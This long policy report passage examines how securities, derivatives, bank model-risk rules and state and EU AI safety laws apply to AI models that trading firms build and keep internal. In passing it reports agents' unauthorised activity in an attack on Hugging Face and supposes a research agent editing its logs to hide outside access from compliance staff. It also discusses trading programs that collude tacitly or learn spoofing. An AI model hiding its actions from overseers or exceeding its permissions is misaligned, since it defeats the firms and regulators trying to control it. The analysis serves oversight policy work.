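In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers. The proposal would have covered those with at least 5% of all brokers' assets, or at least 10% of trading in certain markets, including shares and listed options. The SEC expected this to add fewer than 20 brokers, but they might have included some of the biggest market makers. The added brokers would have had to report serious system faults to the SEC. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

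In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required firms to register as dealers if they regularly supplied the market with offers to buy and sell. Many proprietary trading firms deal in American government bonds, and some did so without registering. Under the rule, they would have had to hold enough capital, keep certain records and open them to inspectors. Hedge fund and cryptocurrency groups sued, and in November 2024 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, ruling that the SEC had defined "dealer" more broadly than the law allowed. The SEC dropped its appeal the following year.

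The third proposal, on predictive data analytics, came closest to a rule about AI. In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. An obvious target would have been an app that nudged customers to trade more because the broker earned money on each trade. Critics complained that the definition of such software was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC also withdrew this proposal in June 2025.

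The rule would hardly have affected proprietary trading firms even if the SEC had adopted it, because it applied to software used in dealings with investors, and these firms have no customers. The other two rules would have covered more trading firms, but they dealt with system reliability, capital and records. None of the three would have required anyone to test what a model could do.

### Should the rules look at orders or at models?

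Most of these rules followed a visible failure and limited what a program could do to the market. One exception is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC proposed in January 2010, almost four months before the flash crash, because smaller errors kept occurring. The predictive analytics proposal was meant to prevent a harm before any crash had made it obvious, but it failed. Regulators also did not respond to every visible failure with a rule. After the losses of August 2007, they did not limit how many funds could crowd into the same shares.

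The rules generally don't cover the model itself, and the main exception is in banking. In their guidance on model risk, American and British bank supervisors ask banks to validate their models, monitor their performance and control the data they use. A proprietary trading firm can follow the same practices, but it doesn't have to answer to a bank supervisor for them because it isn't a bank. The guidance is also mainly about whether a model is accurate and suitable for its job, and wasn't written to assess whether the model could help someone attack a power company.

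The trading industry thinks regulating orders is the right approach. *AI in Trading* (2026), a report by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, argues that risk depends more on the task a model performs than on the technique behind it. As models become more complex, people will be less able to explain how they work, so the FMSB would rather check their outputs and keep the controls separate from the AI. It sees no clear need for special AI rules.

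If a neural network forecasts that a share will rise to $10.03 and nobody can explain why, the firm can still compare the forecast with the later price and block any order worth more than $1 million. The block does not depend on understanding the network, and it would still work if the firm replaced the network with a better one. By contrast, the AFM's demand for explainable algorithms could be very hard to meet, or firms might meet it with explanations that are plausible but wrong.

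This argument is convincing for runaway orders. Knight and Citigroup needed better limits, and a theory of how their software reasoned would not have helped. The argument is less convincing for misconduct. Athena placed its orders deliberately, and a size limit would not necessarily have blocked them. Programs that learn to hold back from competing send smaller orders, so they are even less likely to hit a limit.

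The FMSB accepts that a market-making program might discover, without anyone intending it, that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. It proposes another independent control that looks for forbidden patterns. It also argues that the risk of collusion between programs is no different in principle from that between human traders. This is less persuasive, because humans who collude often leave messages, and the simulated programs that Dou and colleagues studied left none.

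The industry's case also rests on a claim about how firms use AI today. The FMSB reported that no market-facing AI was fully autonomous and that generative AI was not understood to be used directly for trading. In the same month, ESMA wrote that some firms used advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that ordinary algorithms then traded on, often with no human intervention. The two accounts may partly describe the same systems, because the FMSB treats a model that only supplies a forecast as one step removed from the market. But if the algorithm always acts on the forecast, nobody has a chance to object before it trades.

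The FMSB concedes that its conclusion would change if AI ran without human supervision or became part of the controls themselves. Neither the Market Access Rule nor RTS 6 requires a firm to announce either change. Dutch supervisors may now learn of such a change later than before. The AFM ended interim notifications in a 2026 notice, so firms need to notify it only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch market, or start or stop giving clients direct access to one. Between those notifications, a firm could replace a simple formula with a highly autonomous system, and the AFM might not learn of it unless it asked for that firm's validation report.

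## How much of a firm's models can financial regulators see?

Regulators have a lot of detail about a firm's trading but very little about its models. They collect records of orders, register some of the people who design algorithms, and can demand further documents. They can also draw on validation reports, but the firm writes these about itself.

### Orders and trades

The most detailed American record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in shares and options. The SEC proposed it within three weeks of the flash crash and adopted the rule behind it, Rule 613, in 2012. Brokers and exchanges report each step of an order, including changes and cancellations, so investigators can follow it from the firm that created it to the exchange that filled it. With the CAT, most of the work that took an SEC team three months after the flash crash is already done. The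 database also keeps the cancelled orders that investigators need to examine spoofing.

The CAT leaves out futures. The flash crash began in futures, and SEBI's case against Jane Street depended on combining futures with shares and options. An American investigator looking for the same pattern would have to add records from the futures exchanges and the CFTC.

The CAT also can't show why a firm sent an order. Suppose an exchange receives an order to buy 200 shares a tenth of a millisecond after the price changes. That is too fast for a person or a large language model, but the order could come from a simple formula or a small neural network, either of which an AI agent might have designed the week before. The record would look the same in each case.

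The CAT's future is uncertain, mainly because of its cost. According to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, annual costs grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to scrap the system. AllMind AI's *SEC Seeks Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins said at the time that recent reforms had cut projected costs by over $100 million a year and permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information. The end of that reporting matters more for individual investors than for trading firms, which report orders under their own identifiers.

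On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613 (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The proposal would give the SEC direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which the exchanges and FINRA now run jointly (Traders Magazine, *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Atkins said in August that the SEC would first have to check whether it had the resources for this (Roland, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026).

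### The people who design the algorithms

Since 2017 FINRA has required its members to register anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares and similar securities. Anyone who supervises that work day to day must also register. Both groups must pass an exam on trading rules, so that the people who design an algorithm know what it must not do.

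The SEC's 2023 change to its membership exemption gave many proprietary trading firms until September 2024 to join FINRA. Their developers then had to meet the same requirement.

FINRA learns from registration who is responsible for a strategy, but not how the strategy works. Registration also covers only software that can produce orders. FINRA exempts a program that only generates trading ideas, as long as neither it nor a linked system automatically turns them into orders. An engineer who trains a general model for the research department may therefore never appear on the register. If an AI agent does most of the design work, the firm would presumably register the employee who directs it, and FINRA would see nothing unusual in the registration.

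### What European authorities can demand

European authorities have broader written powers. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a national authority can require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies, its main controls, the limits on its systems and how it tested those systems. The authority can ask for this regularly or whenever it chooses, and can request further information at any time about the firm's algorithmic trading and the systems used for it.

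Trade reports in Europe include a code for the algorithm that chose the trade and another for the algorithm that executed it. An official who notices a strange trade can therefore ask about a particular program without first working out which of a firm's hundreds of programs was responsible.

Article 17 does not mention source code or neural network weights. The phrase "further information" may be broad enough to cover both, but an official would have to know to ask for them. The power to request information is also tied to algorithmic trading, so a firm could argue that it does not apply to an agent that only does research.

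### The American fight over source code

In December 2015 the CFTC tried to go further, voting unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. By then more than 95% of trading on American futures exchanges was electronic, and automated systems took part in almost 80% of trading in some markets. Many of the biggest automated traders were proprietary firms that had never registered with the CFTC.

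The proposal would have made such firms register, set up pre-trade controls, and keep a repository of all the source code they used in live trading, with a record of who made each material change, when and why. The CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rules would have applied to the repository, so CFTC staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code provisions the most important and effective in the proposal. The group argued that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The SEC's exact account of Knight Capital's failure supports this argument, because it relied partly on the firm's code history.

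Trading firms objected strongly. Their code was among their most valuable property, and a rival who obtained it could copy a strategy or trade against it. They feared that hackers would steal the code from a government server or that officials would leak it. Their fear of hackers was reasonable. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its company filing system in 2016 and might have traded on what they found.

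Other objections were about due process. Citadel, Hudson River Trading, Two Sigma and many others wanted the CFTC to need a subpoena to see any code. The commissioners have to approve a subpoena, and a firm can contest it in court before handing anything over. Some critics argued that inspection without a subpoena would violate the Constitution.

Critics also told the CFTC that its staff would not understand the code or would learn little from it. The first complaint is mainly a reason to hire better programmers, but the second is more serious. At a public meeting in June 2016, the trading firm KCG, formed from a merger involving Knight Capital, said it would investigate a strange trade by starting with the log files, which record what a system received and did, and might then ask a developer to go through the code. Optiver explained that the logs could show whether an order came from a person,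 a piece of market data, a changed parameter or the code itself.

The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supported a duty to preserve code and track changes but objected to a code "repository". The CFTC replied that it had never intended to collect everyone's code or look at it routinely.

### The revision and the withdrawal

In November 2016 the CFTC published a revised proposal. Firms would have to keep their code, change records and log files for five years, but only if they already produced such records in the normal course of business. Staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" to see them, and the commissioners would have to approve either one. The subpoena was for suspected violations, and the special call was for market oversight, such as finding the cause of a sudden disruption.

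The revision addressed much of the concern about leaks. Staff could read the code at the firm's own offices or on computers with no network connection. The CFTC also pointed out that a federal official who discloses trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. A new threshold based on trading volume reduced the number of affected firms from the CFTC's earlier estimate of 420 to about 120.

Opponents remained dissatisfied because a special call still allowed access without a subpoena. Aelbrecht (2017), in *CFTC’s Quintenz resets RegAT, kills source code rule*, reported the end of the source-code plan in October 2017, after Brian Quintenz became a commissioner. The CFTC formally withdrew all of Regulation AT in June 2020 by a vote of three to two.

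The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out requiring firms to disclose source code "absent a subpoena". It also rejects registering new classes of traders. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source-code plan "likely unconstitutional". Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that parts of the proposal might have gone too far but thought the rest was worth keeping.

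In its place, the CFTC proposed three short principles for exchanges, which it adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that a fixed list of controls from 2015 would soon be out of date and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did. Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, doubted that the principles required anything new because, according to the proposal, exchanges were already dealing with most of the risks.

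The principles deal with disruption, and an exchange can carry them out without knowing anything about a trader's model. The CFTC can still subpoena source code, but it usually does so when investigating a possible violation. This power is little help with silent failures, because they give nobody a reason to investigate.

### What would the code of a neural network reveal?

An ordinary program's source code almost fully describes what the program will do. A careful reader of Knight's code could have seen that the counter no longer stopped Power Peg.

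A neural network is different because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A few hundred lines of code can define a language model, and that same code produces gibberish when the weights are random but fluent text or working software after training.

The CFTC's 2016 definition of source code included "parameters", the settings or variables an algorithm uses to make decisions. A model's weights fit that description, although the CFTC's examples were settings such as the size and price of an order. The CFTC also asked firms how they stored their parameters, so it evidently had not worked out the details.

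An inspector who had a model's weights would still have to run the model to find out what it does. The inspector would need to test a price model on market data, including data from unusual days, and a general model on questions and tasks, including dangerous ones. Reading the weights would reveal almost nothing, because a single weight means little by itself. The TradeFM model has 524 million weights, and reading one every second without a break would take more than 16 years.

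Each item an inspector might request reveals something different.

| Item | What it could reveal | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the trading program | How a forecast becomes an order, and within which limits | Why the model made the forecast |
| Training code and records | The goal, the data and the approximate training compute | What the model learned |
| Weights, with the means to run them | How the model responds to any test the inspector tries | How it responds to everything else |
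| Log files | What the system did, and when | What it would do in other conditions |
| An agent's tools and permissions | What it can reach without anyone's approval | How skilfully it could use them |

Code is better evidence of autonomy than of general capability. An inspector can see from the code that a program sends orders without human approval, or that an agent has access to the internet. Training records would be the quickest way to learn whether a firm was building a general model, since they would show whether it was trained on trillions of words of text or only on market data. But the CFTC's definition covered what a firm used to carry out its trading, and might have excluded the software that trained the model.

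Preserving old weights would be cheap. At two bytes per weight, TradeFM takes up about 1 gigabyte. A firm that saved a new version on each of the roughly 1,250 trading days in five years would need 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Without those copies, an investigator who arrived months after a suspicious trade might be unable to examine the model that made it because the firm had replaced it.

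A record of parameter changes might have exposed the alleged tampering at Two Sigma, which had argued for subpoenas. The revised Regulation AT might still not have exposed it, because the rule covered only futures trading and did not require firms to start logging such changes.

### Banks have to know their own models

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' model risk until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it.

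The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, describes what a well-run bank does. The bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents them. It has each important model criticised by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to force changes, a process called "effective challenge". It normally validates a model before first using it, then keeps comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. It does the same for models it buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

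An inventory of a firm's models would be especially useful for helping a supervisor learn of a powerful one, because the supervisor could read it and ask about particular entries. Proprietary trading firms have no bank supervisor that would expect an inventory, although some may keep a similar list for their own use.

Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly, so banks must decide for themselves how to control them.

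Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed in May that the guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She also called for a review of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI was "fit for the future". The OCC, which supervises national banks, said it and two other agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

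The guidance excludes the systems most relevant here, such as an agent built on a general model. Even for the models it covers, it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which leaves out dangers beyond finance.

### What six hedge funds told the Senate

The staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee made the fullest attempt to find out how trading firms use AI. For their 2024 report, they questioned Citadel, Renaissance Technologies, Bridgewater, WorldQuant, Numerai and AI Capital Management.

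All six firms said that people reviewed their AI systems and trading decisions, but none could name a specific point at which a person had to step in. Some relied largely on their systems, while others thought that trading required human intuition. All of them tested their systems, but at different stages and intervals and with different kinds of staff. They also used different names for their systems, such as "expert systems" and "optimizers", which makes it hard for a regulator to compare firms.

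The staff found that regulators had not made clear how existing rules applied to AI in trading. The staff recommended common definitions, minimum standards for testing and human involvement, and regular audits. They also wanted firms to rate their AI systems as low, intermediate or high risk, report them to the SEC and CFTC, and keep a record of every trade in which AI played a part.

These findings came from what the funds told the committee, and the report does not describe any test of their models. The sample was small and left out proprietary trading firms. The report is still useful evidence about supervision, because a US Senate committee had to ask basic questions that no regulator could already answer.

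The recommendations would have improved on the CAT by linking trades to the models behind them. But they were about investors and market stability, so an auditor following them could check whether a fund had tested its model for accuracy without learning that the model could write malicious software.

### Supervisors are still gathering information

Supervisors have since taken AI more seriously, mostly by studying it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, much as Hall had, that models could learn to profit from crises and that similar models could take similar positions. It decided to keep monitoring these risks and did not propose new rules for trading models.

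Regulators have difficulty monitoring models that firms themselves don't fully understand. In a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, 46% of financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

A March 2025 review of AI in capital markets by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, found that some members relied on existing rules while others were writing new ones. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the largest economies, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI. They lacked shared definitions and comparable data, the same obstacles the Senate staff had met a year earlier.

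American agencies have mostly relied on existing rules. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their obligations stay the same when they use AI. Under these rules, a trading firm is responsible for what its AI does in the market but does not have to tell a regulator that it has built a general model.

### Is it enough to watch the outputs?

Regulators could avoid the problem of interpreting weights by concentrating on a model's outputs, as the FMSB recommends.

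Its report describes a currency dealer whose language models read news, central bank data and analysts' reports. They turn this text into a signal, such as a score for how optimistic the news is. Other models combine the signal with market data to forecast prices, and another program decides what to trade. The system then checks each order against fixed limits. The dealer can judge the language models by comparing their past scores with later prices.

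The FMSB asks that a model at least give the same output for the same input, so that a firm can check it. It also wants every AI system to have a named human owner. It accepts that giving more autonomy to market-making agents that learn as they trade would make it harder to decide how to test them and whether their controls were adequate.

Part of the FMSB's case has weakened since February 2026, when the FMSB argued that existing model-risk guidance, such as SR 11-7, gave firms a sound basis for governing AI. Two months later, American supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a letter that excludes generative and agentic AI, so American guidance no longer covers the language models in the FMSB's example. British guidance for banks and the trading controls still apply.

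Checks on outputs can catch a bad forecast or an oversized order, but they can't show everything a model is able to do. Suppose the dealer uses a powerful general language model only to give each news story a score between −1 and 1. The model can also find weaknesses in computer systems, so it could help an employee break into a hospital's computers. A small model that can only rate news might give exactly the same scores. Both models would then lead to the same forecasts and orders, so regulators could not tell which one the dealer was using from any amount of trading data.

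Better surveillance of orders would not solve this, because a model shows an ability only when somebody gives it a task that requires that ability, and rating the news does not require hacking. The FMSB's argument is about trading risk, so this is not really a fault in it. It becomes a mistake only if a government treats good trading controls as proof that a firm's AI is safe in general.

Output monitoring can cover more than orders, since an agent's outputs also include the code it writes, the messages it sends to other agents and its attempts to reach other computers. Investigators used OpenAI's records of such activity to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. A trading firm could monitor the same activity and would have good reason to, if only to protect its secrets. Neither the CAT nor Article 17 requires it to send these records to a regulator routinely. The records would also show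 only what an agent had already tried to do, so someone would still have to test the model to find a dangerous ability before anyone used it.

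## Do AI safety laws apply to a model that never leaves a trading firm?

California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI models themselves, and both can apply to a model never used outside the firm. But they cover only very large general-purpose models, and each firm has to work out for itself whether it has one.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, three months later, signed a rewritten version that copies much of California's wording.

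### Which firms the state laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, define their terms almost identically. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to pass 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was nearly 80 times that threshold.

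None of this depends on releasing the model. A firm can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

A trading firm's best argument for being outside the laws is that its model is not a foundation model. The laws exempt a model of any size if it lacks any one of broad training data, general output or adaptability to many distinct tasks. A model trained on every order in 9,000 shares has a lot of data, but the data is arguably not broad, and the model outputs only orders or prices. Researchers call such models foundation models, but that does not affect whether the laws apply. A firm would find it much harder to make this argument for a model trained on text, images and market data together.

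The definition also depends on what the developer designed the model to do. A firm might argue that it designed a model to predict prices, even if the model can also write software. A court would probably also consider the training data and the model's abilities, but none appears to have ruled on this yet.

### What a firm would have to do

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and then follow it. The framework has to explain how the firm deals with catastrophic risk, which both laws define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

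- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Several of the subjects that the framework must cover concern unreleased models. The firm must explain how it protects their weights from theft, how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively in-house, and what it does about a model that might get around internal oversight. The laws let the firm set its own standards on each subject, so a framework could describe very light testing and still cover every required subject.

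Every three months, the firm must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York requires the state's agreement. These summaries are closer to a routine report on a private model than anything the financial rules require, but the laws do not specify what an assessment must include or how thorough it must be.

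Developers must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when they deploy a new frontier model. Both laws define deploying as making the model available to a third party, so a firm that keeps its model to itself does not have to publish one. Neither law specifies whether a sister company counts as a third party, which could matter to a group like Jane Street that trades through several companies.

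A firm may remove trade secrets from its published framework if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The public would still learn from even a heavily redacted framework that a trading firm had trained or was training a frontier model.

The table shows where the two laws differ most.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
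| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Registration | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### When the clock starts

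Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm. They include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, if either leads to death or injury, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

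A trading firm would probably encounter this last kind first. For example, a research agent might edit its logs to hide from compliance staff that it was reaching computers outside the firm. The firm would have to decide whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it would have an obvious interest in deciding that it did not.

Both deadlines run from when the firm finds out about an incident. In the OpenAI incident, the company found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If both laws had been in force and this had counted as a critical safety incident, the New York report would have been due on 23 July, 72 days after the first unauthorised message, and the California report on 4 August.

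New York's reporting period might have started earlier. It begins when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and one OpenAI team had seen some of the activity in late May. A firm in New York therefore can't safely wait for an internal inquiry to finish before reporting. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

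### Employees who want to report a danger

California prohibits a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also bans contracts that would prevent these reports, so an agreement like D. E. Shaw's, which has no exception for regulators, would be illegal to the extent that it blocked them. Under the law's whistleblower section, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

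Large frontier developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on any investigation. The protection also covers reports about dangers from smaller foundation models, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

The section's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. AI laboratories have teams with that job, but a trading firm that had never given it to anyone might have no covered employees. A researcher at such a firm who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

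The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the new state office, though the office may decline to review it.

### Penalties, and who would notice

Only large frontier developers face the penalties in the table, and only the states' attorneys general can sue to collect them. At its early 2026 rate, Jane Street would take in New York's $3 million maximum penalty as revenue in about 24 minutes, so the publicity would matter more to such a firm than the fine.

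The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Press reports and people inside the firms played a large part in the trading cases too. Neither law requires a firm that believes it is below the threshold to show the state its compute records, and neither expressly allows officials to test a model.

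California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### An AI office among financial supervisors

New York put its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies, in charge of the RAISE Act. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the department now has authority over large AI developers outside finance. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and it may seek a similar leading role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

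The department is not the main supervisor of trading firms, so the choice is less ideal for overseeing them than it looks. The new office would deal with a trading firm only because the firm had trained a frontier model. But it can pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, so it could alert the SEC or CFTC to a model they did not know about.

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large frontier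 developers pay DIGIT's costs, and DIGIT can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

Registration may be the most revealing duty for a secretive firm. Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a statement with DIGIT. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a trading firm that filed would be listed alongside the AI laboratories. A firm that failed to file would risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount if secrecy is worth billions to the firm.

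### Does the model have to be available in New York?

Law firms have described the reach of New York's RAISE Act differently. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that it applies to developers "who make their models available in New York". On that reading, a trading firm could avoid the act by never letting anyone else use its model. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

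Wiley is right that the act covers a private model that a firm builds or runs in New York. Section 1425 applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". These are alternatives, and "deploy" already means making a model available to others, so "developed" and "operating" would add nothing if the act required availability in every case. The registration section also uses all three verbs.

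The meaning of "in part" is less clear. If researchers in Manhattan design a model and write its training code, they have surely developed it partly in New York, even if the chips are in Texas. The answer is less certain if a British firm builds a model in London and runs it in Finland, but traders in the firm's New York office consult it. If the model's only connection to New York is that it sends orders to the New York Stock Exchange, it might not operate in New York at all, because the exchange's main trading computers are in New Jersey.

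SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is. Under that reading, it is unclear whether the laws cover a firm whose model has no outside users. California's courts usually presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state, so a firm with no staff, computers or users in California would have a good argument that SB 53 does not apply to it.

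Illinois, where Jump Trading and DRW have their headquarters, passed a third law in July 2026. Its compute and revenue thresholds and effective date match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, and says it also protects whistleblowers. An auditor could be the first outsider to examine a trading firm's model, but only after the firm accepted that the law covered it.

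### Europe's exception for internal use

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which display significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates only prices would not normally qualify.

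The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. On the assumptions used earlier, Jane Street's Texas site could perform that many in about a month. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

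These duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, which ordinarily means supplying it to somebody. But under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Under the act, a company can put a system into service by using it itself. The recital exempts a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as people's rights are not affected.

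Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Suppose a market maker in Amsterdam has trained a general model with more than 10^25 operations. If researchers use it only to summarise papers, the exception probably applies. If the firm also uses it to choose among job applicants, the model affects their rights. The case is harder if the model helps set the prices the firm offers. The firm may have no customers in FINRA's sense, but a pension fund that asks it for a price and trades on the answer is arguably receiving a service. Offering prices to everyone on an exchange looks less like a service. Even if both are services, the firm might argue that the model isn't essential if it could manage without it.

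In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo set out several readings under which the act covers models that a company uses only internally, and tested them against the act's exceptions for research and development. One exception is for models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a trading firm would struggle to rely on it once the research was making money. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, so recital 97 may not settle the question.

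The act's separate rules for high-risk systems are unlikely to help, because their list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. If the rules for general-purpose models do apply, the penalties are far larger than in America. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue, 3% would be about $1.2 billion.

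### Federal policy in the United States

No general federal law requires a developer to disclose a private frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Crowell & Moring, the order set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covered. By late July the framework was reportedly almost final, but doubts remained about what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews were truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

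The doubts about voluntariness were well founded. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. The analysis called the result licensing in practice.

A review timed to a release would miss a model that a trading firm never releases. Export controls might work better in principle, because sending a model's weights to an office in London or Singapore can be an export even if no customer uses the model. But officials could only act against a model they knew about, and a trading firm's model would be much harder to notice than Anthropic's.

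Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considered the New York and California laws prime targets. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that the order does not override state law by itself. Overriding it would take a court ruling, an act of Congress or further action by a federal agency.

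In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard with audits and incident reports, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York was still preparing to enforce its own law in November.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a New York trading firm with an Amsterdam office and annual revenue above $500 million is considering four projects. The table gives the most likely result for each.

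| Project | California and New York | European Union | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price-prediction model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not covered, because it is not a foundation model | Not covered, because it is not general-purpose | Whether adding text and other data makes it general |
| A general model above 10^26, used only inside the firm | New York's law applies in full except for the transparency report; California's does too if the firm has enough connection to the state | Covered if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | Whether making markets is a service to third parties |
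| An open-weight model that the firm trains further | Not covered unless the firm itself uses more than 10^26 operations | Original developer remains responsible unless the firm's changes are very large | Whose training compute counts |
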